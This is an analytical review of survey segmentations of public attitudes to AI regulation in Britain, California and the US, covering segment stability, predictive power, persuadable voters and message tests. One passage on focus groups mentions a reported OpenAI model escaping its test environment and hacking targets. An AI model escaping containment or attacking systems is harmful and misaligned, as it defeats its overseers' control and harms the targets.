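$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}=\frac{\arccos(0.64)}{\pi}\approx 0.28$$

So more than a quarter of people would cross the line in four months, even though the national figures hardly changed. Dividing people into four or five groups would add more lines to cross. The true correlation is probably even lower, since this estimate is based on 1,089 people and seems to exclude those who answered "not sure" in either wave.

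Much of that movement may not be real. People misread questions, or hesitate between two answers and pick a different one the second time. Classification error also makes people appear to change segment. In the invented survey used earlier, the model misplaces 19% of class A and 6% of class B. If nobody changed class between two such surveys, and the errors were independent, 17% of people would still seem to have switched.

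Latent transition analysis deals with this problem. As *Latent transition analysis in organizational psychology* explains, it extends latent class models to surveys that question the same people repeatedly, and estimates how likely the members of each class are to be in each class the next time. For two surveys, the probability of a person's two sets of answers is

$$P(\mathbf{y}_1,\mathbf{y}_2)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_j\,\tau_{jk}\,P(\mathbf{y}_1\mid j)\,P(\mathbf{y}_2\mid k)$$

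Here π_j is the size of class j in the first survey, and τ_jk is the probability that a member of class j belongs to class k in the second. The model treats class membership as uncertain and the answers in both surveys as imperfect signs of it, so it can attribute some inconsistent answers to error and count only the rest as movement. Analysts can also add traits or events to the model, for instance to see whether people who lose a job are more likely to move into an alarmed class.

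Movement between classes can only be measured if the classes mean the same thing in each survey. *What if parental love is conditional …?*, a study of children's self-esteem, describes the usual checks. The researchers first confirmed that each survey gave the same number of profiles. They then required each profile to have the same average answers every time, then the same spread of answers, and finally the same size. After each step they compared three scores that weigh fit against complexity, including BIC, and accepted the restriction if at least two improved. Only the number of profiles and the average answers have to match, and a difference in sizes is itself a finding.

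No published study seems to have applied latent transition analysis to a national public's attitudes to AI. The nearest is *Profiles and transitions of psychological adaptation in AI-assisted Japanese language learning*, which followed language learners through a semester and sorted them into positive, moderate and maladaptive profiles. The moderate profile made up 46% or 47% of the sample in all three surveys, but many of its members changed. By the second survey, 27% of them had left, equal to about 12.5% of the whole sample, and about 12.9% of the sample had joined from the other profiles. The positive profile kept more of its members, about 84% from one survey to the next.

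We can learn little from these figures about how long a member of the public stays an Alarmed Populist, because a semester of lessons is meant to change people. But they show that a segment's share can stay steady while many people move in and out of it, which matters to any campaign that keeps a list of supporters by segment.

The data for a first test of whether segments are stable among the American public may already exist. Annenberg's two survey waves share five questions on AI, which is fewer than methodologists recommend for finding classes but enough to try. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists* uses a national panel from 2023 to 2025, though its questions are more about AI researchers than about AI.

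Magistro and two colleagues have a grant from the Russell Sage Foundation to track the four belief types from the 2023 survey. They plan four surveys over 18 months, with 2,000 Americans in each. The foundation's summary says no existing data set follows these attitudes over time, but it doesn't say whether the same 2,000 people will answer each survey. If they do, the researchers could estimate how many Complementers become Substituters as AI spreads through workplaces. With new people each time, they could measure only how the size of each group changes.

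## Whether the segments predict policy views and political action

Campaigners use segments to guess things they haven't asked people about, such as which laws they would support or whether they would sign a petition. Diffusion claims that its six British groups predict policy preferences and voting "more reliably than any single demographic variable", and it makes a similar claim for its five Californian groups. It gives percentages for each group, which allow a partial test of these claims, but no statistical comparison with age, education or party.

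To avoid the circularity that Hine and colleagues pointed out in the climate study, the test needs a question that the analysts did not use to build the segments. For a yes/no question, the share of variation in people's answers that the segments explain is

$$R^2=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(p_k-\bar p)^2}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

Here w_k is the size of segment k, p_k is the share of its members who say yes, and p̄ is the share of the whole sample who say yes. The result is 0 if the share saying yes is the same in every segment, and 1 if everyone in some segments says yes and everyone in the others says no.

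### Strong laws in California

Diffusion asked Californians whether strong laws should force companies to make AI safe or whether people should trust companies to innovate responsibly. The table applies the formula to Diffusion's rounded figures.

| Segment | Share | Support strong laws | Gap from average (points) | Contribution to the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market Optimists | 14% | 48% | −22.4 | 0.0071 |
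| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 70% | −0.4 | 0.0000 |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 81% | +10.6 | 0.0016 |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 82% | +11.6 | 0.0025 |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | 69% | −1.4 | 0.0001 |

The contributions add up to 0.0112, before rounding, and average support is 70.4%, so

$$R^2=\frac{0.0112}{0.704\times 0.296}\approx 0.054$$

The segments explain about 5% of the variation, though sampling error means the true figure could be from roughly 3% to 8%. A canvasser who guessed that every Californian supports strong laws would be right for 70.4% of people. A canvasser who also knew everyone's segment would change the guess only for Market Optimists, and would be right for 71.0%.

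Market Optimists account for nearly two thirds of the explained variation. Among the other 86% of Californians, the segments explain only about 2% of the variation. Hopeful Regulators are far more excited about AI than Cautiously Disengaged people, yet the two groups support strong laws almost equally.

Even 5% may be too high. Diffusion doesn't list this question among its indicators, but its analysts set out to find supporters and opponents, so they may have preferred a set of clusters that differed on regulation.

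The groups do add information about people's faith in government action. Alarmed Populists are the keenest on strong laws, but only 55% of them think the government can fix the problems of AI. Hopeful Regulators are less keen on strong laws, yet 76% of them want the government to take a direct role in solving problems. The two questions may not have had identical wording, but a campaigner who knew only how worried people were would probably make the mistake of expecting more faith in government action from the Populists.

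### Worry and health data in Britain

The same formula gives a much higher figure for concern about AI in Britain. The table also shows opinions on whether the National Health Service (NHS) should share anonymised patient data with trusted researchers and companies to develop treatments.

| Segment | Share | More concerned than excited | For sharing NHS data | Against sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
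| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 27% | 71% | 24% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 46% | 46% | 42% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% | 42% | 50% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 62% | 22% | 50% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% | 23% | 69% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% | 40% | 47% |

Average concern is 69.2%, and the segments explain

$$R^2=\frac{0.0584}{0.692\times 0.308}\approx 0.27$$

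or 27% of the variation. But concern was one of the indicators, so this figure mostly shows that the model did what the analysts designed it to do.

The NHS question is a better test, because the indicators didn't cover health data. The segments explain about 10% of the variation in support for sharing and 7% of the variation in opposition. The two figures differ because some people were unsure, including 28% of the Uncertain Middle. A canvasser who guessed "against" for everyone would be right 48% of the time, and one who knew each person's segment would be right 56% of the time. This is the strongest evidence in either survey for Diffusion's claim.

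Single demographic traits predict less well than the segments on the questions where the two can be compared. British women are ten points more likely than men to be concerned about AI, and a gap of that size explains only about 1% of the variation in concern. The claim that the segments predict better than "any single demographic variable" is therefore probably true, but it is a weak test, because campaigns can combine age, education, income and party, and they usually know most of these before they know anyone's segment.

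### Laws that nearly everyone wants

The segments predict views on regulation poorly because most people in almost every segment want it. In Britain, 78% said the government should have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, while 10% preferred to trust companies to manage safety voluntarily. On a separate question, 85% wanted stronger laws, including 94% of Pragmatic Sceptics and 96% of Alarmed Populists, the two most worried groups. The other four groups must therefore have averaged about 79%.

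The climate segments show the same pattern. Maibach and colleagues measured support for each policy on a scale from 1 to 4. On a treaty to cut American emissions by 90%, the Alarmed averaged 3.51 and the Dismissive 1.49. On funding renewable energy research, the averages were 3.84 and 2.96. The gap between the same two groups was more than twice as large on the treaty, the policy that divided the country.

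Support for regulating AI is also high in other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was well above the midpoint of the scale in all seven countries. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly, as did those who knew more about it, but political ideology made no difference. This is a little surprising, because the literature review in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) describes opinion on regulation as often split between left and right. The left and right may both have agreed because saying that AI "requires regulation" doesn't commit anyone to a particular law.

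Diffusion writes that its British groups all want regulation but differ in how strongly they want it. This is plausible and consistent with the national figures, in which 44% of Britons strongly preferred government powers and another 34% somewhat preferred them. But the text of the report doesn't break down the strong preferences by group.

Questions that make people give something up would probably separate the groups better. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in three ways, including whether they aimed at safety or innovation. People chose the safety proposals 12 percentage points more often, and the preference was stronger among those who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. A segmentation that predicted choices like these would be more useful to a campaign than one that predicted support for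 "strong laws".

### Predicting policy views without groups

Researchers can also predict policy views from continuous scores, without dividing anyone into groups. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021. They measured four general values, with four questions each:

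- individualism, the belief that people should look after themselves without interference from society
- egalitarianism, a preference for greater equality between groups
- aversion to risk in everyday life
- scepticism about technology

They then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates many relationships at once and allows for error in measuring each value. The model explained 20% of the variation in support for government regulation of AI. When they removed the direct effects of the four values, leaving demographic traits and the benefits people expected from AI, it explained 8%.

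Expected benefits were central to whether people supported the *use* of AI but added little to the explanation of their views on regulation. Removing the effect of expected benefits lowered the share of variation in those views that could be explained only from 20% to 19%. Older and more conservative people were warier of AI but also less keen on government regulation. These results support the idea behind the Hopeful Regulators, that liking AI and wanting rules for it are separate attitudes. But a researcher can represent that idea by giving each person two scores, without defining a separate type of person.

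Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to predict support for slowing AI development and for banning advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans. Demographic traits, political orientation and exposure to AI explained 6 to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself raised this to between 20 and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

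Perceived risk was the average of only four questions, on extinction and on harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations. It had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans, so the risk score alone would explain 36% and 41% of the variation. Part of these correlations could come from the question format, because people who tend to agree with any statement would score high on both perceived risk and support for bans.

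Bullock and colleagues also conclude that people who trust the government favour regulation, but their main measure of trust in government was, on its own, almost unrelated to support for slowing AI (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01). A positive relationship appears only after controlling for trust in AI companies and in AI systems. People who trust the government tend to trust the companies too, so a campaign couldn't find supporters of regulation by looking for people who trust the government.

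None of these percentages is directly comparable with the 5% for California. Bullock and colleagues averaged three questions for each policy, and Maibach and colleagues averaged nine, which cancels out some of the random error in individual answers. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' figure describes an underlying scale of support that their model infers from people's answers. A single yes/no question discards all differences in strength. If support follows a bell curve, the share explained falls to roughly

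$$R^2_{\text{yes/no}}\approx R^2_{\text{scale}}\times\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where p is the share who say yes and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that separates yes from no. With 70% support, the multiplier is 0.58. For the averaged questions, the reliability figures in the two papers give a further reduction, to about 47% of the published value for nine questions and 70% for three. The last column of the table is therefore a rough estimate.

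| Predictors | Published share explained | Equivalent for one yes/no question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic traits, climate policy (Maibach and colleagues) | 1% | under 1% |
| Six climate segments (Maibach and colleagues) | 41% | 11% |
| Demographic traits, politics and exposure to AI (Bullock and colleagues) | 6–8% | 2–3% |
| The same, plus trust and perceived risk (Bullock and colleagues) | 46% | 18% |
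| Demographic traits and expected benefits (O'Shaughnessy and colleagues) | 8% | 5% |
| The same, plus four values (O'Shaughnessy and colleagues) | 20% | 12% |
| Five Californian segments (Diffusion) | not published | 5% |

The Californian segments predict views on regulation about as well as demographic traits and expected benefits combined, and much less well than models that include values or perceived risk. Small differences in the last column are not meaningful because the surveys had different questions, dates and samples. But the table does not support the idea that the segments predict these views far better than ordinary background questions.

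The Californian groups probably do worse because the analysts built them from many attitudes at once, including excitement about AI, which has little to do with wanting laws on AI. Dividing people into groups matters less, since cutting a bell-shaped score into five well-placed groups preserves about 92% of its variation. A campaign that only wanted to find supporters of regulation could ask four questions about risk and add up the answers.

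### Petitions and letters to politicians

Views on policy matter less to a campaign if the people who hold them never act. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) caution in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of research on public attitudes, that attitudes do not translate directly into action. The AI Compass surveys asked about political activity, but the questions seem to have covered activity of any kind, not only on AI.

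In Britain, 57% of Alarmed Populists and 53% of Pragmatic Sceptics had signed a petition in the past year, and about a quarter of each group had contacted their Member of Parliament. By contrast, Diffusion reports that 45% of Market Optimists "did nothing at all". It warns politicians that supporters of strong rules will punish them, while opponents mostly won't turn up.

The report gives the share of Market Optimists who did nothing (45%), but for the two worried groups it gives the share who signed a petition. The 55% of Market Optimists who did something is about the same as the worried groups' petition figures. However, the share of the worried groups who did anything at all must be at least as high as those figures and may be much higher. The report doesn't give that share, or the share of Market Optimists who signed petitions. The worried groups may well be more active, but the published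 figures don't show by how much.

Even a large gap in political activity between the groups would not mean that worry about AI makes people active. Pragmatic Sceptics are the best educated of the six groups, and educated people tend to be more active in politics whatever the issue. Someone who signed a petition about a local hospital would also count as active, even if they had never considered writing to a politician about AI.

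The Californian segments differ less in voter registration than Diffusion's descriptions suggest. Diffusion writes that the Market Optimists' influence is limited by "low electoral participation", but 82% of them are registered, compared with 93% of Hopeful Regulators, 89% of Alarmed Populists, 83% of the Cautiously Disengaged and 80% of Pragmatic Skeptics. Segment membership explains about 2% of the variation in registration, though people who are registered do not always vote.

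The sample may also have exaggerated some of these differences. The 200 extra "tech-savvy" adults all had to be registered to vote and politically active. If many of them were Hopeful Regulators, a group that knows a lot about AI, that would help explain why the group looks so engaged.

### Does worry about AI change votes?

The British groups differ more clearly in how they intend to vote. Among Pragmatic Sceptics, support for the governing Labour Party fell from 40% at the 2024 election to 16%, and 40% now intend to vote for the left-wing Green Party. Among Disengaged Traditionalists, 40% intend to vote for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, as do 34% of the Uncertain Middle. The Alarmed Populists are split between the Greens (28%) and Reform (25%).

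Diffusion also found that people leaving Labour were more worried about AI than those staying, and wrote that "AI anxiety is reshaping the electoral map". It says elsewhere that this anxiety is not the only cause of the shift, but a single survey can't show that it is a cause at all.

The voters gave little sign that AI was changing their votes. When the survey asked which issues mattered most to them, 29% chose the cost of living, 23% immigration, 17% the NHS and 11% jobs. AI was in the low single digits. Diffusion replies that AI already affects prices, hiring and health care, so people may worry about it under other names. That may be true, but someone who leaves Labour because food is expensive has not changed her vote because of AI, even if algorithms set some prices.

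Other traits could produce the same pattern. Disengaged Traditionalists are mostly older and have the lowest social grade, while Pragmatic Sceptics are younger and mostly middle class. Differences in age and class could easily lead people to different parties, whatever they think of AI. Women are more worried about AI than men and are leaving Labour faster, so gender alone would create some link between worry and switching. Switching parties could also change people's views of AI, if those who move to the Greens or Reform then adopt their new party's suspicion of technology companies.

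Diffusion argues that trust in government determines which party worried voters choose. Those who still think the state can act turn to the Greens, and those who don't turn to Reform. Its main examples are the Pragmatic Sceptics and the Disengaged Traditionalists. But only 10% of the Pragmatic Sceptics, supposedly the more trusting group, trust the government to control AI, compared with 18% of the public. The two groups also differ widely in age, class and experience of AI, and those differences may explain their choice of party better than trust does.

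Its regional figures don't fit the argument well either. In Scotland, 51% of people have no trust at all in the government to control AI, and Reform's support rose by 21 points. In the East Midlands, 64% have no trust at all, and Reform's support rose by only 11 points.

The measure of switching is uncertain. YouGov asked people in late 2025 to recall how they had voted 17 months earlier, and some probably misremembered. Only 14.7% recalled voting Conservative, compared with an actual share of 23.7%. Diffusion acknowledges this but did not weight the sample to match the real result. If former Conservatives who now support Reform told YouGov that they had voted Reform at that election, the survey would have counted them as loyal voters. Surveying the same people before and after they changed party would avoid this problem and would also show whether worry about AI came first.

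## How many people can be persuaded

Campaigners who sort the public by attitude usually hope to find a persuadable middle: people who have no firm view on AI risk and might be won over. Estimates of this group's size range from 5% of the public to more than half, mostly because definitions of "persuadable" differ. Sometimes the people a strategist calls persuadable already agree with the campaign.

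### From 5% to a majority

A single survey question can produce nearly the whole range of estimates, depending on how the middle is defined. Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, asked 2,036 Americans in late summer 2025 how they felt about AI in products and services. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports that 19% were mostly excited, 17% somewhat excited, 12% somewhat concerned and 21% mostly concerned, while 27% felt an equal mix and 5% didn't know. The middle is 5% if it includes only people who didn't know, 27% if it includes only those who felt an equal mix, and about 60% if it includes everyone outside the two "mostly" groups.

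*Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) defines the middle broadly, as everyone who is neither very comfortable nor very uncomfortable with AI. It reports a survey of registered voters for Navigator Research, a project run by Democratic pollsters, and places a majority of Americans in this group. But 60% of the voters wanted more regulation, including a majority of those who viewed AI favourably, so people with mild feelings about AI can still have a clear opinion on regulating it.

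The share of people who appear undecided also depends on how the question is worded. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, put two similar questions to Americans in early 2026. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, 39% were pessimistic and 29% were not sure. On the other question, 44% were optimistic about AI's "future development" and 41% were pessimistic, which leaves 15% who were neither.

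The table puts these figures beside the groups from the segmentations.

| Who counts as the middle | Place and year | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't know if they are excited or concerned (Fathom) | United States, 2025 | 5% |
| Uncertain Middle (Diffusion) | Britain, 2025 | 11% |
| Equally excited and concerned (Fathom) | United States, 2025 | 27% |
| See high risks and high benefits (Bao and colleagues) | United States, 2020 | 29% |
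| Not sure about AI's long-term impact (Blue Rose Research) | United States, 2026 | 29% |
| Cautiously Disengaged (Diffusion) | California, 2025 | 30% |
| "Shiftable" segments (Diffusion) | California, 2025 | 33% |
| Uncertain or disengaged (Diffusion) | Britain, 2025 | 35% |
| Neither mostly excited nor mostly concerned (Fathom) | United States, 2025 | 60% |

Six of the nine figures lie between 27% and 35%, so a reader might conclude that about a third of the public is persuadable. But they describe different people. The 30% and the 33% in California come from the same survey, and not one respondent belongs to both groups. (Rafe and colleagues' AI Ambivalent class is missing from the table because, despite its name, it consists of the least worried people in their sample.)

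### What an answer in the middle can mean

Suppose three people tell a pollster they are equally excited and concerned about AI. One expects it to cure diseases and destroy her job, so a campaign would have to convince her that the dangers outweigh the benefits. Another expects it to change very little, and the campaign would have to give them a reason to care. The third has never thought about it and picked the noncommittal answer, so the campaign would have to start with basic facts.

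Researchers can distinguish ambivalence from indifference by asking about good and bad effects separately. If P is a person's rating of the benefits and N the rating of the risks, a standard index of ambivalence is

$$A=\frac{P+N}{2}-|P-N|$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, someone who rates both the benefits and the risks at 7 scores 7, and someone who rates both at 1 scores 1. An enthusiast who rates the benefits at 7 and the risks at 1 scores −2. A person with no opinion who rates both at 4 scores 4, the same as someone who has thought hard and expects moderate amounts of both. A survey can distinguish these two people only if it offers a "don't know" option.

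Most members of the groups that Diffusion calls disengaged, in both California and Britain, are more concerned than excited about AI, so they are less undecided than the name suggests. But people who stop having mixed feelings don't all become concerned. Between September 2024 and late summer 2025, the share of Fathom's respondents with equally mixed feelings fell from 34% to 27%, while the excited share grew by four points and the concerned share by three. These are only national totals, but they give a campaign for regulation no reason to assume that undecided people will come to support it.

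### Changing minds or getting people to act

Persuasion changes what someone thinks, while mobilisation gets someone who already agrees to act. Diffusion calls the Pragmatic Skeptics and Alarmed Populists "shiftable", though they are the most worried Californians and the most supportive of strong laws. The next table splits each segment into people who already support strong laws and people who don't, as percentages of all adults in the state.

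| Segment | Already support strong laws | Oppose them or are unsure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market Optimists | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 16.1% | 6.9% |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 20.7% | 9.3% |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 11.3% | 2.7% |
| Alarmed Populists | 15.6% | 3.4% |

People in the two shiftable segments who already agree with the campaign make up 27% of all adults, and those who don't make up only 6%. About four fifths of the people left to persuade are in the other three segments, with the largest share in the Cautiously Disengaged. Diffusion describes the Cautiously Disengaged as open to persuasion but unlikely to mobilise, and advises campaigns to start elsewhere. Its proposals for the shiftable segments are therefore mainly about mobilisation. It suggests registering more Pragmatic Skeptics to vote, and says the Alarmed Populists need "direction".

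In Britain, Diffusion identifies the same two segments as the most electorally volatile. Their members might change which party they support, but nearly all of them already want stronger laws. It also calls British women a large persuadable bloc, because 17% of them are undecided about how to vote, compared with 5% of men.

Mobilisation makes sense when most people want regulation but few treat it as a priority. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, calls this a "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, and points to the lack of mass demonstrations and grassroots pressure. Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although it had gained more importance in a year than any other. In an AP-NORC poll before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health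 Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). The leading issues in Gallup's poll were the economy, health care and the war with Iran (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

Mobilisation still takes some persuasion, since a person who wants strict rules may have to be convinced that AI matters as much as the price of food. The other side can also win over supporters. Diffusion describes the Cautiously Disengaged as the most susceptible to the technology industry's message, which they rated 63% convincing, but its own figures show higher ratings from the Alarmed Populists (72%) and the Hopeful Regulators (75%).

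Campaigns may not have to convince people that a catastrophe is likely before asking for their support. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes focus groups with American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. In the July round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and an emergency "kill switch". However, focus groups can't show how common that attitude is.

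### Before and after messages in California

Diffusion asked Californians about three policies before and after showing them messages in favour. It reports the share in favour and the net support (the share in favour minus the share against). The other two columns are calculated from these figures and may be off by a percentage point.

| Policy | In favour | Against | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
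| Privacy protection | 81% → 86% | 7% → 4% | 12% → 10% |
| Civil rights protection | 73% → 80% | 8% → 6% | 19% → 14% |
| Rules against discrimination | 73% → 78% | 9% → 10% | 18% → 12% |

Support rose by 17 points across the three policies. The share answering "neither" fell by 13 points, so most of the gain seems to have come from people without an opinion and little from opponents. Opposition to rules against discrimination may have grown slightly.

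In describing its methods, Diffusion doesn't mention a control group, so the messages may not have caused all of the change. People who answer the same question twice in one sitting may guess what the researchers hope to hear, or may be influenced by the questions in between. Such influence may explain why support for strict rules rose by seven points during the Australian survey of August 2025. Diffusion also doesn't mention interviewing anyone again, so the gains could have disappeared within a week.

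Diffusion's figures don't support its statement that the largest shifts came from the segments that had been furthest from supporting regulation. Net support among Market Optimists rose by eight points on privacy and nine on civil rights, the same as in the whole sample. The largest shift, 14 points on civil rights, was among the Alarmed Populists, who were already among the keenest on regulation. The Cautiously Disengaged stood out on only one published result, a nine-point rise in the share who thought human oversight of AI was important, compared with four points overall.

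### Experiments with a control group

Battiston and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read either nothing or an invented politician's statement about AI, automation and jobs, which was pessimistic, optimistic or balanced. Because participants were assigned to these groups at random, differences between those who read a statement and those who didn't can be attributed to the statement.

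Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. A real campaign would probably achieve less, because these readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

The experiment also gives some evidence on who can be persuaded. Before reading anything, participants wrote down how they thought AI and automation were affecting jobs. A language model classified 37% of the answers in the control group as pessimistic, 23% as balanced, 11% as optimistic and 30% as "don't know". Battiston and colleagues report that statements mostly weakened people's existing views, and that optimists drove most of the rise in concern about job losses after the pessimistic statement. That can't be quite right for the average effect,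 which was 12 points, because optimists were so few that more than half of them would have had to change their answers to produce most of it. Optimists' views probably shifted most, but other people's shifted too. Either way, people with no view were not the easiest to persuade. Members of Britain's Uncertain Middle also gave campaign messages low scores.

The pessimistic statement changed people's views on policy but did not make them more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by about three points, mainly among people without a clear view. The paper's conclusion that politicising AI reduces mobilisation therefore applies only to those two statements, not to the pessimistic one, which is closest to what a campaign for regulation would say. Of all participants, 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did when given a link at the end of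 the survey.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference in policy views between the groups. A survey of that size would probably have detected an effect that was still 6.7 points, but it could easily have missed one that had shrunk to three points. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of Germany's government had also given people other things to think about.

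Arguments about how soon AI will transform work have had even less effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults. The survey took place in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog. Some participants read a forecast that transformative AI would arrive by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group read none. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but support for retraining or a universal basic income hardly changed.

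### Warnings of catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which remained much higher. A campaign can therefore talk about extinction without drawing attention away from jobs or privacy.

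Such warnings seem weaker at getting people to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The trial measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. These scores seem to be relative to each other, since the highest is exactly 100, so the 14 may not mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, far more than in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, but this may be because signing was easier.

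Wilson's pilot study and the Harvard event had suggested that much larger changes of mind were possible, but neither had a control group. The Harvard event also mainly persuaded newcomers to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that none of the self-described experts raised their estimate of the risk, and 20% lowered it.

The Engagious focus groups suggest that a real incident can make catastrophe more believable. In July, participants heard that the heads of AI companies had warned of disaster, which convinced liberals much more than conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked targets including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizeable persuasive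 effect, but it didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it rewrote other arguments between the rounds.

### How long does persuasion last?

Facts may have a longer-lasting effect than a politician's statement. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv with more than 1,500 American workers. They randomly assigned people to work for a human manager or an "AI boss", and varied whether the work contained positive, negative or no information about AI. Weeks later, the information had shifted people's views on the use of AI in government decisions, but having had an AI boss made little difference. However, the workers had to handle the information as part of a paid job, and a campaign can seldom get that much attention.

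Research on other subjects gives little reason to expect lasting effects from a single conversation. In experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems and skilled human persuaders tried to change people's minds. At a later follow-up, about 14% of the AI's original effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test with charity donations, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers detectably affected a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. If the effects of arguments about AI risk fade as quickly, a campaign would do better to ask people for a signature immediately than to count on their support at the next election.

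## Whether matching messages to segments works

The effects of a message tend to fade, so a campaign might try to get more out of each one by writing a version for each segment. Better tailoring is one of the main reasons to pay for a segmentation. There is plenty of advice on how to tailor messages about AI, but much less evidence that tailoring persuades more people than one good message would.

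### Advice, and what campaigns have done

Diffusion advises British campaigners on whom to address, where, and with what message. It says Pragmatic Sceptics want detailed proposals they can question, Alarmed Populists want visible proof that humans are in charge, and Disengaged Traditionalists will listen only when AI affects their daily lives. It recommends reaching the Populists through traditional media, local media and Facebook rather than Reddit or TikTok. Nobody in its five focus groups could name a credible British voice on AI, so it urges funders to support popular figures with a reach like David Attenborough's.

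Choosing a platform is a poor way to reach a segment. Hopeful Regulators are the most likely to use TikTok, at 39%, but they are only 12.8% of the public, so those on TikTok make up 5.0% of British adults. TikTok users in four of the other segments make up another 15.3%. Diffusion gives no figure for the Uncertain Middle, so Hopeful Regulators would be at most a quarter of a TikTok audience. The same calculation puts Pragmatic Sceptics at no more than 36% of a Reddit audience. Most people who saw an advertisement aimed at either segment would belong to a different one, unless the campaign could narrow the audience further.

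Most documented uses of this research are aimed at politicians. In July 2025, TechEquity used the Californian segments to recruit two focus groups, but its public report on the survey uses statewide totals, such as the 70% who want strong laws, and doesn't present the segments. The policy memos that Diffusion and TechEquity worked on in April 2026 were meant to inform California's next leaders. An organisation trying to convince a legislator that voters support regulation will usually find one large majority more useful than a breakdown into five groups.

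The Safe AI campaign in Australia also took its research to politicians, holding a discussion with AI experts at Parliament House in Canberra on 14 May 2026. According to Minderoo Foundation's *Building trust in AI. Unlocking adoption* (2026), the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, attended with two ministerial colleagues and a delegation of members of parliament. The foundation's account of the campaign highlights national figures, including the 69% of Australians who chose strict rules over minimal ones when given only those two options.

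Diffusion says the Californian segments are "already informing strategy" for legislators, campaigners and advocates, but it doesn't name any of them or describe a message that a campaign sent to one segment. On the industry side, CalMatters reports that Meta spent nearly $30 million on influencing Californian politics in 2025, including $20 million for a political committee that supports candidates who favour AI deregulation. The figures don't show whether Meta divides voters into segments.

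### Five messages on a dial

The British AI Compass survey included a dial test that shows how each segment rated the same messages. Respondents heard recordings of five messages in random order:

- **Copyright:** AI companies should need creators' consent, and should pay them, before using their work.
- **Independent regulator:** the AI Security Institute, a government body, should become independent and have legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems.
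- **Workers:** workers and unions should have a say in how employers use AI.
- **Long-term risk:** Britain should build safeguards now to keep AI under human control.
- **Innovation and growth:** Britain should lead in trusted AI through a flexible approach with clear rules based on risk.

While listening, respondents rated how persuasive the message was on a slider from 0 to 100. The slider started at 50, and they had to move it at least once every two seconds. They gave a second rating after the message ended. The table shows Stone's results for the second rating.

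| Segment | Share | Copyright | Regulator | Workers | Long-term risk | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 84 | 79 | 79 | 77 | 61 |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 83 | 77 | 77 | 71 | 66 |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 69 |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 70 | 69 | 65 | 68 | 75 |
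| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 66 | 61 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
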